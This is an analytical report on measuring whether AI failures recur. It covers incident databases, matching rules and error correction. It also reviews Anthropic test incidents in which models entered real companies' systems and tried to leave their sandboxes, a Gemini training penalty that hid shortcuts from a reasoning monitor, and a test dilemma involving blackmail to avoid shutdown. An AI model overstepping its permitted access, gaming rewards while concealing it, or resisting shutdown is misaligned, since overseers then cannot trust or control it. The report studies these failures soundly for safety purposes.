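RiskNet is unusual in having a published test of how it groups reports. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used keywords and a language model to find 264,776 reports of specific AI events among about 683 million items, mostly English and Chinese news articles. Comparing every pair of reports would have taken too long, so their software retrieved the 150 closest matches for each report by full text and the 150 closest by a summary of the event's main features. A classifier then estimated whether the report and each match described the same incident.

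The team still needed a rule for turning pairs into groups. Suppose one article describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, another describes a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, and a third covers both. The third article matches each of the others, so if one match is enough to join a group, all three become one incident. When Zhang and colleagues tried this rule, more than 260,000 reports, nearly the whole dataset, ended up in one group. They switched to a stricter rule that lets a report join a group only if it matches every report already there.

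In a test on incidents that AIID and AIAAIC editors had already grouped, only 51% of the pairs that the software linked described the same incident, and the software found 82% of the true pairs. The final groups were better than those figures suggest, scoring 0.895 for overlap with the editors' groups on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the software divided 351 incidents into 476 groups, or 36% too many, and an analyst could mistake the 125 extra groups for repeats. If the same excess applied to the full dataset, its 54,386 groups would represent about 40,000 incidents. This estimate is rough because most of the full dataset comes from ordinary news, not from curated databases.

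A further problem for studying recurrence is that the classifier's listed features do not include the event's date or place. It compares details such as the main actor, the AI system, the cause and the result, so two ambulance obstructions by the same company's robotaxis, six months apart, would match on almost everything it compares. The full articles would probably mention the dates, but the software uses the full text only to find candidates. Adding the date and place would be an obvious improvement, since RiskNet already extracts both.

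Even if RiskNet grouped every report correctly, it would show only which reports describe the same event. It has no equivalent of the AIID's "variant" to connect two events that share a failure mode.

### Can a language model sort the incidents?

A researcher might look for repeats among incidents in the same category. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify AIID incidents by severity, cause and type of risk, among other things. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers and eight language models classified the same 10 incidents. The reviewers then settled their differences, and the team compared each model's answers with the reviewers' agreed answers.

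The reviewers scored only 0.31 for agreement on how severe the harms were, while the two researchers who labelled pairs of drug reports scored 0.67 on a similar scale. This is discouraging for a rule that requires "substantially similar" harms, because people who disagree about how serious two harms were may also disagree about whether the harms were alike.

After the team rewrote part of the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classification schemes. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the team tested the model on the same 10 incidents it had used to improve the instructions. The team also measured the model's agreement with the reviewers' joint answers, but measured the reviewers' agreement only with each other. This probably favored the model, because each reviewer had helped write the joint answers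 and would likely have agreed with them more. With only 10 incidents, one changed answer can also move a score by 10 percentage points. The team plans a larger study.

The models also varied in how consistently they classified the same incident across three runs. Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent only 69% of the time. With the less consistent model, a pair of incidents could match on one run and not on the next.

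Better classification would still not identify recurrences, because the categories are broad. The tracker's most detailed scheme for types of risk has 24 categories. RiskNet uses a similar scheme, and its most common category, a lack of capability or robustness, accounts for about a fifth of its classifications. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose and a robot that fails to detect a glass wall could both belong in that category. Two incidents in the same category are worth comparing, but the shared category is weak evidence that they have the same failure mode.

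### Is there a recurrence rate?

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in this literature to estimating recurrence, but it instead uses methods from disease monitoring to assign each type of AI incident to one of six phases, from no known occurrence to rare and mitigated. If a safety measure stops working, a type can move back from "endemic and mitigated" to "endemic and unmitigated".

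They applied this to 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID, described in 565 reports, from July 2014 to February 2025. They measured exposure by the miles autonomous vehicles drove in California. Their matching rule is very loose, since any incident involving an autonomous vehicle counts as the same type. A car that brakes for no reason and a car that misses a stop sign count toward the same rate. If that rate fell after a software update and later rose, the update might have stopped working, or a different fault might have appeared.

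The data are also sparse, with no incidents in 57% of the months, and reports came an average of 170 days after the incident. An analyst who dated crashes by their reports could easily blame a fix for a crash that happened before the fix.

Abraham and colleagues estimated the delays and tried to correct for them, as well as for media attention and exposure. They concluded that statistical models alone could not determine the risk, even for vehicles, where California's compulsory crash reports provide a check. They recommended that experts make the final judgment, aided by the models. This seems reasonable for deciding whether a type of harm is spreading, but an expert who wants to know whether a particular repair stopped the harm from recurring would need to examine the individual crashes.

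### When the second event isn't news

Databases that depend on the press are also affected by changes in news coverage, which no matching rule can correct. The first case of a chatbot giving a child a dangerous dose may make national headlines, while the tenth may not be reported at all. But a famous first case can also make journalists look for more, and an overdose that a local paper would once have ignored becomes part of a national story.

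Suppose the invented chatbot harms 20 children in the six months before a fix and 20 in the six months after it, with the same number of conversations in each period, so the fix did nothing. If journalists lose interest and cover eight of the earlier cases but only two of the later ones, the database will show a 75% fall in harm. If the story becomes famous and they cover two of the earlier cases and eight of the later ones, the database will show that harm quadrupled. Removing every duplicate and dating every event correctly would not change either result.

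The bias can also vary by subject. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD monitor's coverage into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of attention, some receive a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share may shrink because fewer harms occur or because editors lose interest in it.

The database's staff can create a similar effect. After reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier incidents, which added a cluster of Kosovo incidents to the summer 2026 batch. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harms occurred. The search was worthwhile because it preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but a researcher comparing Kosovo before and after a repair would have to account for the search.

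Publicity about a harm can also lead to more publicity. Abraham and colleagues describe an AIID blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran an article whose headline presented the post as a study. Such coverage may prompt more reporting, much as drug warnings do, and the resulting articles then become new reports in the database.

The number of incidents in the AIID also depends on what it accepts as an incident. It normally excludes a chatbot's false answer that nobody relies on, or an invented citation that a lawyer removes before filing. If courts persuaded lawyers to check every citation, the AIID might record far fewer incidents involving invented citations, even if chatbots invented cases as often as before. The drop would reflect a real reduction in harm, but it would not show that any developer had repaired a chatbot.

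Researchers can study some harms without relying on the news. Courts issue orders about invented citations whether or not journalists write about them, so a researcher could search the same courts' records for equal periods before and after a fix. The orders would still omit invented citations that judges didn't notice, and judges may check more carefully after a famous case.

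## When has a changed AI system repeated the same failure?

Anyone who claims that an AI failure recurred has to decide how much of the system can change before its failures count as new. For example, court records could show that lawyers kept filing invented citations after a developer tried to stop its chatbot from producing them. But if little except the chatbot's name stayed the same between March and June, the invented citations in June might count as a new failure.

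### What can change between two events

The invented dosing chatbot got its new instruction on 1 April. Any of these changes could follow before the June complaints:

| Part | Example of a change | What happens to the April fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The developer replaces the model in May | The instruction is still there, but the new model may follow it less reliably |
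| Instructions | An engineer shortens them and deletes the line about children | The fix is gone |
| Filters | The developer adds software that blocks answers containing a child's dose | Users are safer, though the model may still write bad answers |
| Connected tools | The chatbot starts looking up doses on the web | It may copy an adult dose from a leaflet |
| Users | Parents begin to send photos of medicine labels | Nothing in the system has changed, but it has to handle questions nobody tested |

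After any of these changes except the last, the developer could argue that the June chatbot is a new system, so its failures are new. By that argument, a company that updates its product every week would never have a recurrence. A family could argue that a chatbot with the same name is the same chatbot, which would hold the developer to a repair even if no part of the March chatbot remained.

It seems better to check what happened to the fix. If the developer kept the April instruction when replacing the model, it evidently meant the instruction to work on the new model too, and an adult dose in June is a recurrence. If an engineer deleted the instruction in May, the harm also recurred, but for a different reason, and the record should note that the fix was no longer in place. Fixes made by retraining are easier to lose by accident because they exist only in the weights. A replacement model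 built from an earlier starting point won't have them unless the developer repeats the training.

### Three matching rules

Even if the system is the same, two failures can match in one respect and differ in another. Three rules are worth comparing:

| Two events match if they share | Evidence needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| A visible result | The system's outputs, and what happened to people | Users, victims, journalists, courts |
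| A mechanism | Logs, settings, saved copies of each version, and experiments on them | The developer |
| A missing safeguard | A dated history of which protections were in place, and an analysis of what each would have stopped | The developer and any supplier that runs part of the system |

In March, the chatbot ignored the child's age and recommended an adult-sized dose. If in June it recommends an adult-sized dose for a toddler because it converted the child's weight from pounds to kilograms incorrectly, the visible result is the same but the mechanism is different. The missing safeguard is also the same, because checking every dose against the safe range for the child's stated weight would have stopped both recommendations. If the chatbot instead ignores a nine-year-old's age and recommends a sleeping pill that children shouldn't take at all, the mechanism is the same as in March but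 the visible result is different.

The main advantage of the visible-result rule is that outsiders can apply it. But it also groups unrelated failures, such as the child cases and the kidney cases if the result is defined as "a dangerous dose". The mechanism rule is more useful to an engineer, but it depends on a diagnosis, and nobody can inspect a language model and identify the broken part. The safeguard rule is the most relevant to whether a repair worked, but it is useless if the safeguard is vague, since "better testing" would have stopped almost any failure in this field. An analyst should name a particular protection, preferably one that the developer had installed or promised.

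### Four incidents at Anthropic

Four incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how much the answer depends on the rule for what counts as the same failure. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

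All four took place during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave it access, and it entered the systems of real organisations unconnected to the exercise.

| Model | When it happened | Disclosed | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | September | 1 |
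| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably April | July | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and 23 July | July | 1 |
| Internal research model | Probably June | July | 1 |

Two of the dates are inferences. The Opus 4.7 incident is dated to April because Anthropic wrote in July that the earliest of the first three incidents dated from then, and Opus 4.7 was the oldest of those three models. The research model's incident is dated to June 2026 because its written reasoning gave that as the apparent date. The number of events is also open to argument. Anthropic counts four runs of Opus 4.7 that attacked the same company as one incident, although each run was a separate intrusion.

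Nobody fixed the faulty set-up between these events. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the security firm that built the exercises, knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began. The failure therefore happened repeatedly, but it did not *recur* in the sense of happening again after a fix.

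Anthropic announced three incidents in July, described its improvements on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and disclosed another incident in September. The September disclosure concerned the earliest of the four incidents, so dating them by disclosure would wrongly suggest that the improvements failed within days.

An earlier attempt to fix the models' behaviour is harder to rule out than a fix to the set-up. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same behaviour before, and it changes its training from one model to the next. But it probably hadn't made a change aimed at one of the two problems it later identified, a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, because it hadn't been tracking that problem closely.

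### Do the four incidents share a failure mode?

All four incidents had the same visible result, because in each a model entered a real outside system without permission. They also lacked the same safeguard, if the safeguard is defined as isolation from the internet. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended.

The mechanisms are less alike. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. Mythos 5 saw plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet, but kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it wasn't, and stopped only when it later recognised a real company. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally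 made its task impossible. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but almost always treated the outside machines as part of the exercise.

Anthropic tested some of these differences by returning to a point in the original record, changing the model's input, and letting the model continue from there. This resembles the "independently fixable" test for software flaws because it shows whether one change would have stopped more than one failure.

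Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which acted against the target in 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of replays with the extra evidence. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. When the research model was replayed from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again in only 5.5% of replays, but it stopped in all of them when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real.

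In replays with Mythos 5, the researchers strengthened the signs that the target system was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model went from acknowledging that the target might be real in about 11% of replays to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan, but in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

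Telling models when a system was real might therefore have stopped the research model, but it would probably have done little about Opus 4.7. By that test, these are separate failures. However, reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope worked in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, and in 40% when it came three steps earlier. The researchers found the same pattern for Opus 4.7 and the research model. The fact that one fix partly worked on all three suggests that they share something. Anthropic calls it recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

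The analyst's answer thus depends on how detailed a description of the mechanism they choose and when they ask. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models act as their developers intend. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had behaved recklessly. Anyone who had matched the incidents by mechanism in July would have had to redo the comparison, even though the events hadn't changed.

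Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have done this work. The two affected organisations that the company had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the January incident. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since agreed to investigate, with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff.

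The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The visible result and the mechanism may be similar, but sealing off Anthropic's exercises would not have prevented this incident.

### Did the failure recur for the industry?

According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems during a test in May 2026. They reportedly retrieved no information. Irregular ran that test as well, apparently with another faulty set-up. CNN reported in August that Meta had also confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during testing.

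These are not recurrences for any one system, because Gemini, Claude and Meta's model are different systems. One could still treat the whole industry as the thing that failed, and news coverage encourages this view. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

The dates weigh against calling Google's case an industry recurrence. Google's incident happened in May, before anyone had issued a warning. OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures in July, and Google's incident became public in September, so the publication dates alone would wrongly suggest that Google had ignored a warning. For Meta, too, the relevant date is that of the test, not the news report.

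Anthropic's and Google's cases are more closely related than similar mistakes at two unconnected companies would be, because both involved the same supplier, Irregular. The CVE rule for shared code would count one flaw if a single faulty component at Irregular opened the connection in both cases, and two if staff made separate mistakes in separate set-ups. Irregular's configuration records could show which happened, but Claude's and Gemini's outputs could not.

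OpenAI's July incident is less similar. Its models got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, while Claude used a connection that someone had left open, so repairing that flaw would not have closed Anthropic's connection.

A failure can recur for the whole industry only after the industry has adopted a fix. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. If a model enters a real system through another open connection in a test covered by those requirements, the failure will have recurred for Anthropic, even if the model has a different name. If it happens at a company that never adopted similar requirements, the fix didn't reach that company, just as the ARM repair had not yet reached Android phones. That would be a reason to extend the fix to more companies rather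 than replace it.

### Grok in May and July 2025

By contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI announced a fix between two episodes involving its chatbot, Grok. In May 2025, Grok's account on X began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions that had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish the instructions, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

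In July, the same account posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to code that fed the bot, not the underlying language model. For about 16 hours, old instructions had led Grok to echo the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones.

| Matching rule | Do the two episodes match? |
|---|---|
| Visible result | Yes, if the result is "offensive political posts"; no, if it is a particular claim |
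| Mechanism | Partly: the wrong instructions were active both times, but they got there differently and had different effects |
| Missing safeguard | Yes, if the safeguard is a check on changes to the instructions before they reach the public |

The safeguard rule is the most informative here. xAI had promised in May to control the bot's instructions better, but unsuitable instructions went live in July. Either the new checks failed to catch the July update or the update was able to bypass them, so it is reasonable to say that the failure recurred.

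xAI could fairly reply that it had promised to stop unauthorised edits, and that a faulty update is a different problem. This is the photo viewer again, with a patch that blocks one kind of image and lets in another. The causes also come from xAI's own account, which outsiders can't fully check. But the dates are clear, and here they support a claim of recurrence that they rule out for the faulty set-up in the Claude incidents.

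### What does a re-test prove?

A developer can test a repaired system instead of waiting for another incident. Anthropic did this with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and its results show how much the conclusion about whether a failure has recurred can depend on the test.

The researchers first put the newer models into the original records, just before the earlier models took harmful steps. On the Mythos 5 record, Opus 5 held back every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 about 23% of the time. A re-test using only this record would have given Opus 5 a perfect score. On the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5.1 did so about 75% of the time.

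These replays covered only one step, and the newer models were continuing another model's work. So the researchers also built simulated exercises that ran from the beginning. One was a capture-the-flag task that no model could solve without going outside the permitted systems. Others, mostly ordinary software tasks, tested whether a model would try to escape its *sandbox*, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

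| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did clearly better than Mythos 5 in both columns, but in the capture-the-flag task it did worse than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company. So whether the newer models look repaired depends partly on which older model they are compared with. Anthropic cautions against using these figures to rank the models precisely, because the results depend on how an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour.

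A more serious limitation of the capture-the-flag test is that it doesn't measure how often the newer models would mistake the real internet for a simulation, as a model did in two of the real incidents. In the test, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic also can't repeat the original conditions exactly, because that would mean letting a model attack real companies.

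Comparing product generations also can't show which change helped, because so much changes at once. In an experiment that comes closer, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it with a wider range of exercises on appropriate boundaries. In some of these, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting that. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower means less biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1. Because both had the same starting point, the extra exercises explain this difference more convincingly than they would explain one between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

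Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few early exercises of this kind. It released the version without them, partly because its staff found that version more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Either version could have been released under the same name, and their failure rates might have differed.

### Training on the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on cases like the one that went wrong can improve its re-test score without repairing the wider problem. The Anthropic researchers were working on an earlier failure in which Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

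The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of situations. A developer who looked only at the 3% score might have declared the problem nearly solved.

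In another set of training examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These situations looked much less like the test, but training on them produced the same improvement with about 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also did better in an audit.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies of a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one specific trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The value of this kind of re-test therefore depends on how broadly one defines the failure. If it is defined as giving adult doses of paracetamol to three-year-olds, training on thousands of such conversations may well fix it. But under a broader definition, such as ignoring facts about the patient, the same training could produce a perfect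 score on paracetamol while the chatbot still gets ibuprofen wrong.

The same risk applies to the 2026 incidents. Anthropic has added its new simulated exercises to the tests it runs before releasing a model. These exercises will be useful for detecting a recurrence only if the company doesn't also train its models on close copies of them.

### When a fix removes the warning sign

A re-test can also miss a recurrence because the fix changed the evidence that testers look for. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. For example, developers may find a statement that the model is taking a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without doing what the user asked.

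*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty for shortcuts at Google that accidentally affected a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solution features associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common during the training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

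If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start the figures would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The model would be taking more shortcuts than before, including about four times as many silent ones. But a monitor who counted words related to shortcuts, which is how Google measured the 61% fall, would think the problem had more than halved.

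A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and training rewards both. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to write less about its shortcuts. The experiment was small and did not form part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

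Written reasoning can mislead a monitor even if nobody has penalised that reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 record, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning repeatedly described everything as a simulation. The system flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

The dosing chatbot's failures could also become harder to detect in a more ordinary way. Suppose the developer trains the chatbot never to write a number of milligrams for a child, and then searches the June conversations for "mg". The search finds nothing, even though the chatbot has told some parents to give "two of the tablets you take yourself", which is the same overdose without the unit. To find these cases, someone has to check something the fix didn't target, such as whether following the advice would give the child too much.

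### What a sound re-test needs

The developer should first replay the March conversation on both the old and the repaired chatbot. If the old version no longer gives an adult dose, a good answer from the new one is little evidence that the repair worked. The developer therefore has to save the old version, with its instructions, filters and tools, before repairing it.

The developer should then test the chatbot on fresh variations, with other medicines, ages and wordings. Someone who did not design the fix should write them, and nobody should use them for training. A failure on a variation doesn't necessarily mean that the old failure survived. For example, the chatbot might now handle children correctly but recommend doses that are too high for kidney patients. The developer should decide before testing whether that counts as the same failure, or it will be tempted to choose a definition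 that excludes the failures it finds.

Each case needs many runs, as the research model shows. In July, Anthropic gave the model's stopping on its own as one reason for cautious optimism, but the model stopped in only about one in 18 of the later replays. A developer needs more clean runs to rule out a rarer failure.

The developer also has to test the version that people are using, and repeat the test when an important part changes. If the product has filters, the developer should ideally test it with them on, to see whether users are protected, and with them off, to see whether the model would repeat the failure if a filter missed something or someone deliberately switched the filters off. The filters had been deliberately switched off in the exercises that led to the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. Anthropic found that the filters in some of its released products would have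 blocked those incidents, although the models themselves would have continued.

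## How far can the counting rule shift the estimated recurrence rate?

Good tests can show whether one repair held, but to learn how often its repairs fail, a company has to count. The answer depends heavily on what it counts, because people use "recurrence rate" for at least three different quantities.

In an invented example, a company that runs driverless delivery vans repairs 40 failures, and its vans then have 200 more incidents. Investigators with unlimited time would find that 20 of the 200 are recurrences and involve three of the repaired failures. One of the three, braking for no reason, accounts for 12 of the 20.

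| Quantity | The company's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of later events that are recurrences | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Share of fixed failure modes that return | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| Rate of harm per unit of exposure (braking only) | 10 events in 1 million miles before the fix, 12 in 4 million after | Down 70% |

Each of these figures can change while the others stay the same. If the company adds a risky feature that causes 200 incidents of a new kind, the first figure halves to 5%, even though the repairs are no better. If it doubles its fleet, the number of braking incidents may double with no change in the rate.

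Except where a named study supplies them, all the figures in the examples below are invented too.

### Loose and strict matching rules

The company doesn't have unlimited time, so it uses a matching rule to decide which of the 200 incidents are recurrences. The rule's sensitivity is the share of true recurrences it identifies, and its specificity is the share of other incidents it leaves out. A loose rule might match any two incidents with a similar result, while a strict one might also require proof of the same cause.

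| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 40% |
| Specificity | 80% | 99% |
| True recurrences found, out of 20 | 19 | 8 |
| False matches, out of 180 other events | 36 | 1.8 on average |
| Total counted as recurrences | 55 | 9.8 |
| Observed share of the 200 events | 27.5% | 4.9% |

The true share is 10%, but one analyst would report 27.5% and another 4.9%. The general formula is:

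observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first term covers the recurrences that the analyst finds, and the second covers the false matches. The loose rule gives 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.275, and the strict rule gives 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.049.

False matches add up, as they do with duplicate drug reports, because the company has nine unrelated events for every recurrence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem for rare posts that break a platform's rules. The company will overstate the share of recurrences under the loose rule unless the true share is above 80%, and understate it under the strict rule unless the true share is below about 1.6%.

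A loose rule can also hide progress. Suppose the company's better repairs cut the true share from 10% to 1%. With the loose rule, the observed share falls only from 27.5% to about 21%, because almost all the matches are now false.

The company also has to know whether an error rate applies to each comparison or to each incident. Suppose it tests a rule and finds that only 1% of unrelated pairs of incidents match. Although that sounds like the strict rule, an analyst has to compare each later incident with all 40 repaired failures. If the comparisons are independent, an unrelated incident has about a 33% chance of matching at least one of them, and the company would wrongly count about 60 of the 180 other events as recurrences. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents, warns about a similar mismatch, in which researchers measure a detector's sensitivity on types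 of defect but count the defects turn by turn.

A total can be nearly correct even when many of the individual decisions are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. Because these partly cancelled out, the 24 errors moved the overall share by only 4 percentage points. Errors like these are acceptable when estimating a rate, but not when telling a particular family whether the failure that hurt them had happened before.

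### Working back to the true share

An analyst who knows the error rates can reverse the formula. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical tests, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it step by step:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected recurrence rate is (0.275 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75, or 10%, under the loose rule and (0.049 − 0.01) ÷ 0.39, also 10%, under the strict rule. Before correction, the two analysts' estimates were 27.5% and 4.9%, which differ by a factor of more than five.

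The agreement between the rules' corrected estimates depends on knowing their error rates. If the company believes that the loose rule's specificity is 85% when it is actually 80%, its corrected share is 15.6%. If it believes the specificity is 75%, the corrected share is 3.6%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than four, although each comes from an error of only five percentage points.

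Analysts measure error rates on a sample of cases whose true status is known, and a small sample leaves those rates very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 women without HIV. An analyst with only 32 incidents known not to be recurrences would have the same problem.

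The corrected figure can be impossible. If the company counted only 15% of incidents as recurrences with the loose rule, the formula would give a true share of about −7%. This could be due to chance, or the specificity could be higher than the company thinks. In the recommender study, three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative because the researchers estimated specificity from only three labelled examples. The formula also fails if the rule matches recurrences and other events equally often, because the denominator is then zero and the matches contain no information about which incidents are recurrences.

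No correction helps if a detector finds nothing. In one dataset in *Catching One in Five*, the automated check reported none of the defects present. When a check catches only about a fifth of defects, a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%.

Error rates may also differ between the sample and the events the company wants to count. Suppose the company measured the loose rule's specificity on city streets, where it is 80%, but half of the 180 other events happened on motorways, where it is 70%. The observed share would be 32%, and the correction would give 16% instead of 10%. FDA staff found a much larger difference between random pairs of drug reports and pairs about the same drug.

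Researchers often have to assume that error rates are constant. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers measured the model's sensitivity (87%) and specificity (97%) on 164 pairs of items and used these figures to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. They acknowledge that the correction assumes the same error rates across all pairs.

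A strict counting rule can lower the estimated recurrence rate. Hospital readmissions are an example, because to count them, researchers must recognise when two admissions belong to one patient. In *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) tested the matching rule for English hospital records on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care. The rule wrongly matched 0.2% of the records that belonged to different patients but missed 4.1% of true matches. As a result, it understated the readmission rate by 3.8%.

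The 3.8% error was small but unevenly spread. The odds of a missed match were about 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, so a comparison of readmissions between those groups would have been misleading. Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources*, simulated records with a true readmission rate of 8.8%. Standard matching gave 7.4% when errors in patients' identity numbers were random, and 6.9% when the errors were equally common but tended to occur in records with other mistakes. The average error rate is therefore not enough to predict the bias, a point that *Reflections on modern methods* makes about matching errors in general.

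With only 200 incidents, the van company would do better to have people investigate all 55 that the loose rule matched and a random sample of the other 145. The correction is more useful when there are too many incidents to read.

### Broad and narrow failure modes

The second quantity, the share of fixed failure modes that return, depends on how finely the company divides its failures. The company could list its 40 repairs as 40 narrow failure modes, such as "brakes for a plastic bag" and "brakes for a shadow", or group them into five broad ones of eight repairs each, such as "braking errors" and "parking errors".

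Three of the narrow failures recur, each in a different broad group. In a fourth group, a van makes a new mistake that no repair was meant to prevent.

| How the company groups its 40 repairs | Failure modes | Modes that return | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Broadly | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The vans behaved identically in both rows, but the recurrence rates differ for two reasons. First, a broad mode counts as returned if any one of its eight repairs fails. If each repair had an independent 7.5% chance of failing, a group of eight would have a 46% chance of at least one failure. Second, a new failure within a broad mode, like the one in the fourth group, counts as a recurrence, although it would not on the narrow list.

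Both figures are correct. The 80% is useful to a passenger who wants to know whether the vans still have braking problems, but it doesn't show that four fifths of the repairs failed. The 7.5% is a better measure of how many repairs failed, provided that the company didn't define failures so narrowly that almost nothing could count as a repeat. If the company treats "brakes for a white plastic bag" and "brakes for a blue plastic bag" as separate failure modes, the share of failures that return will be close to zero however bad the repairs are.

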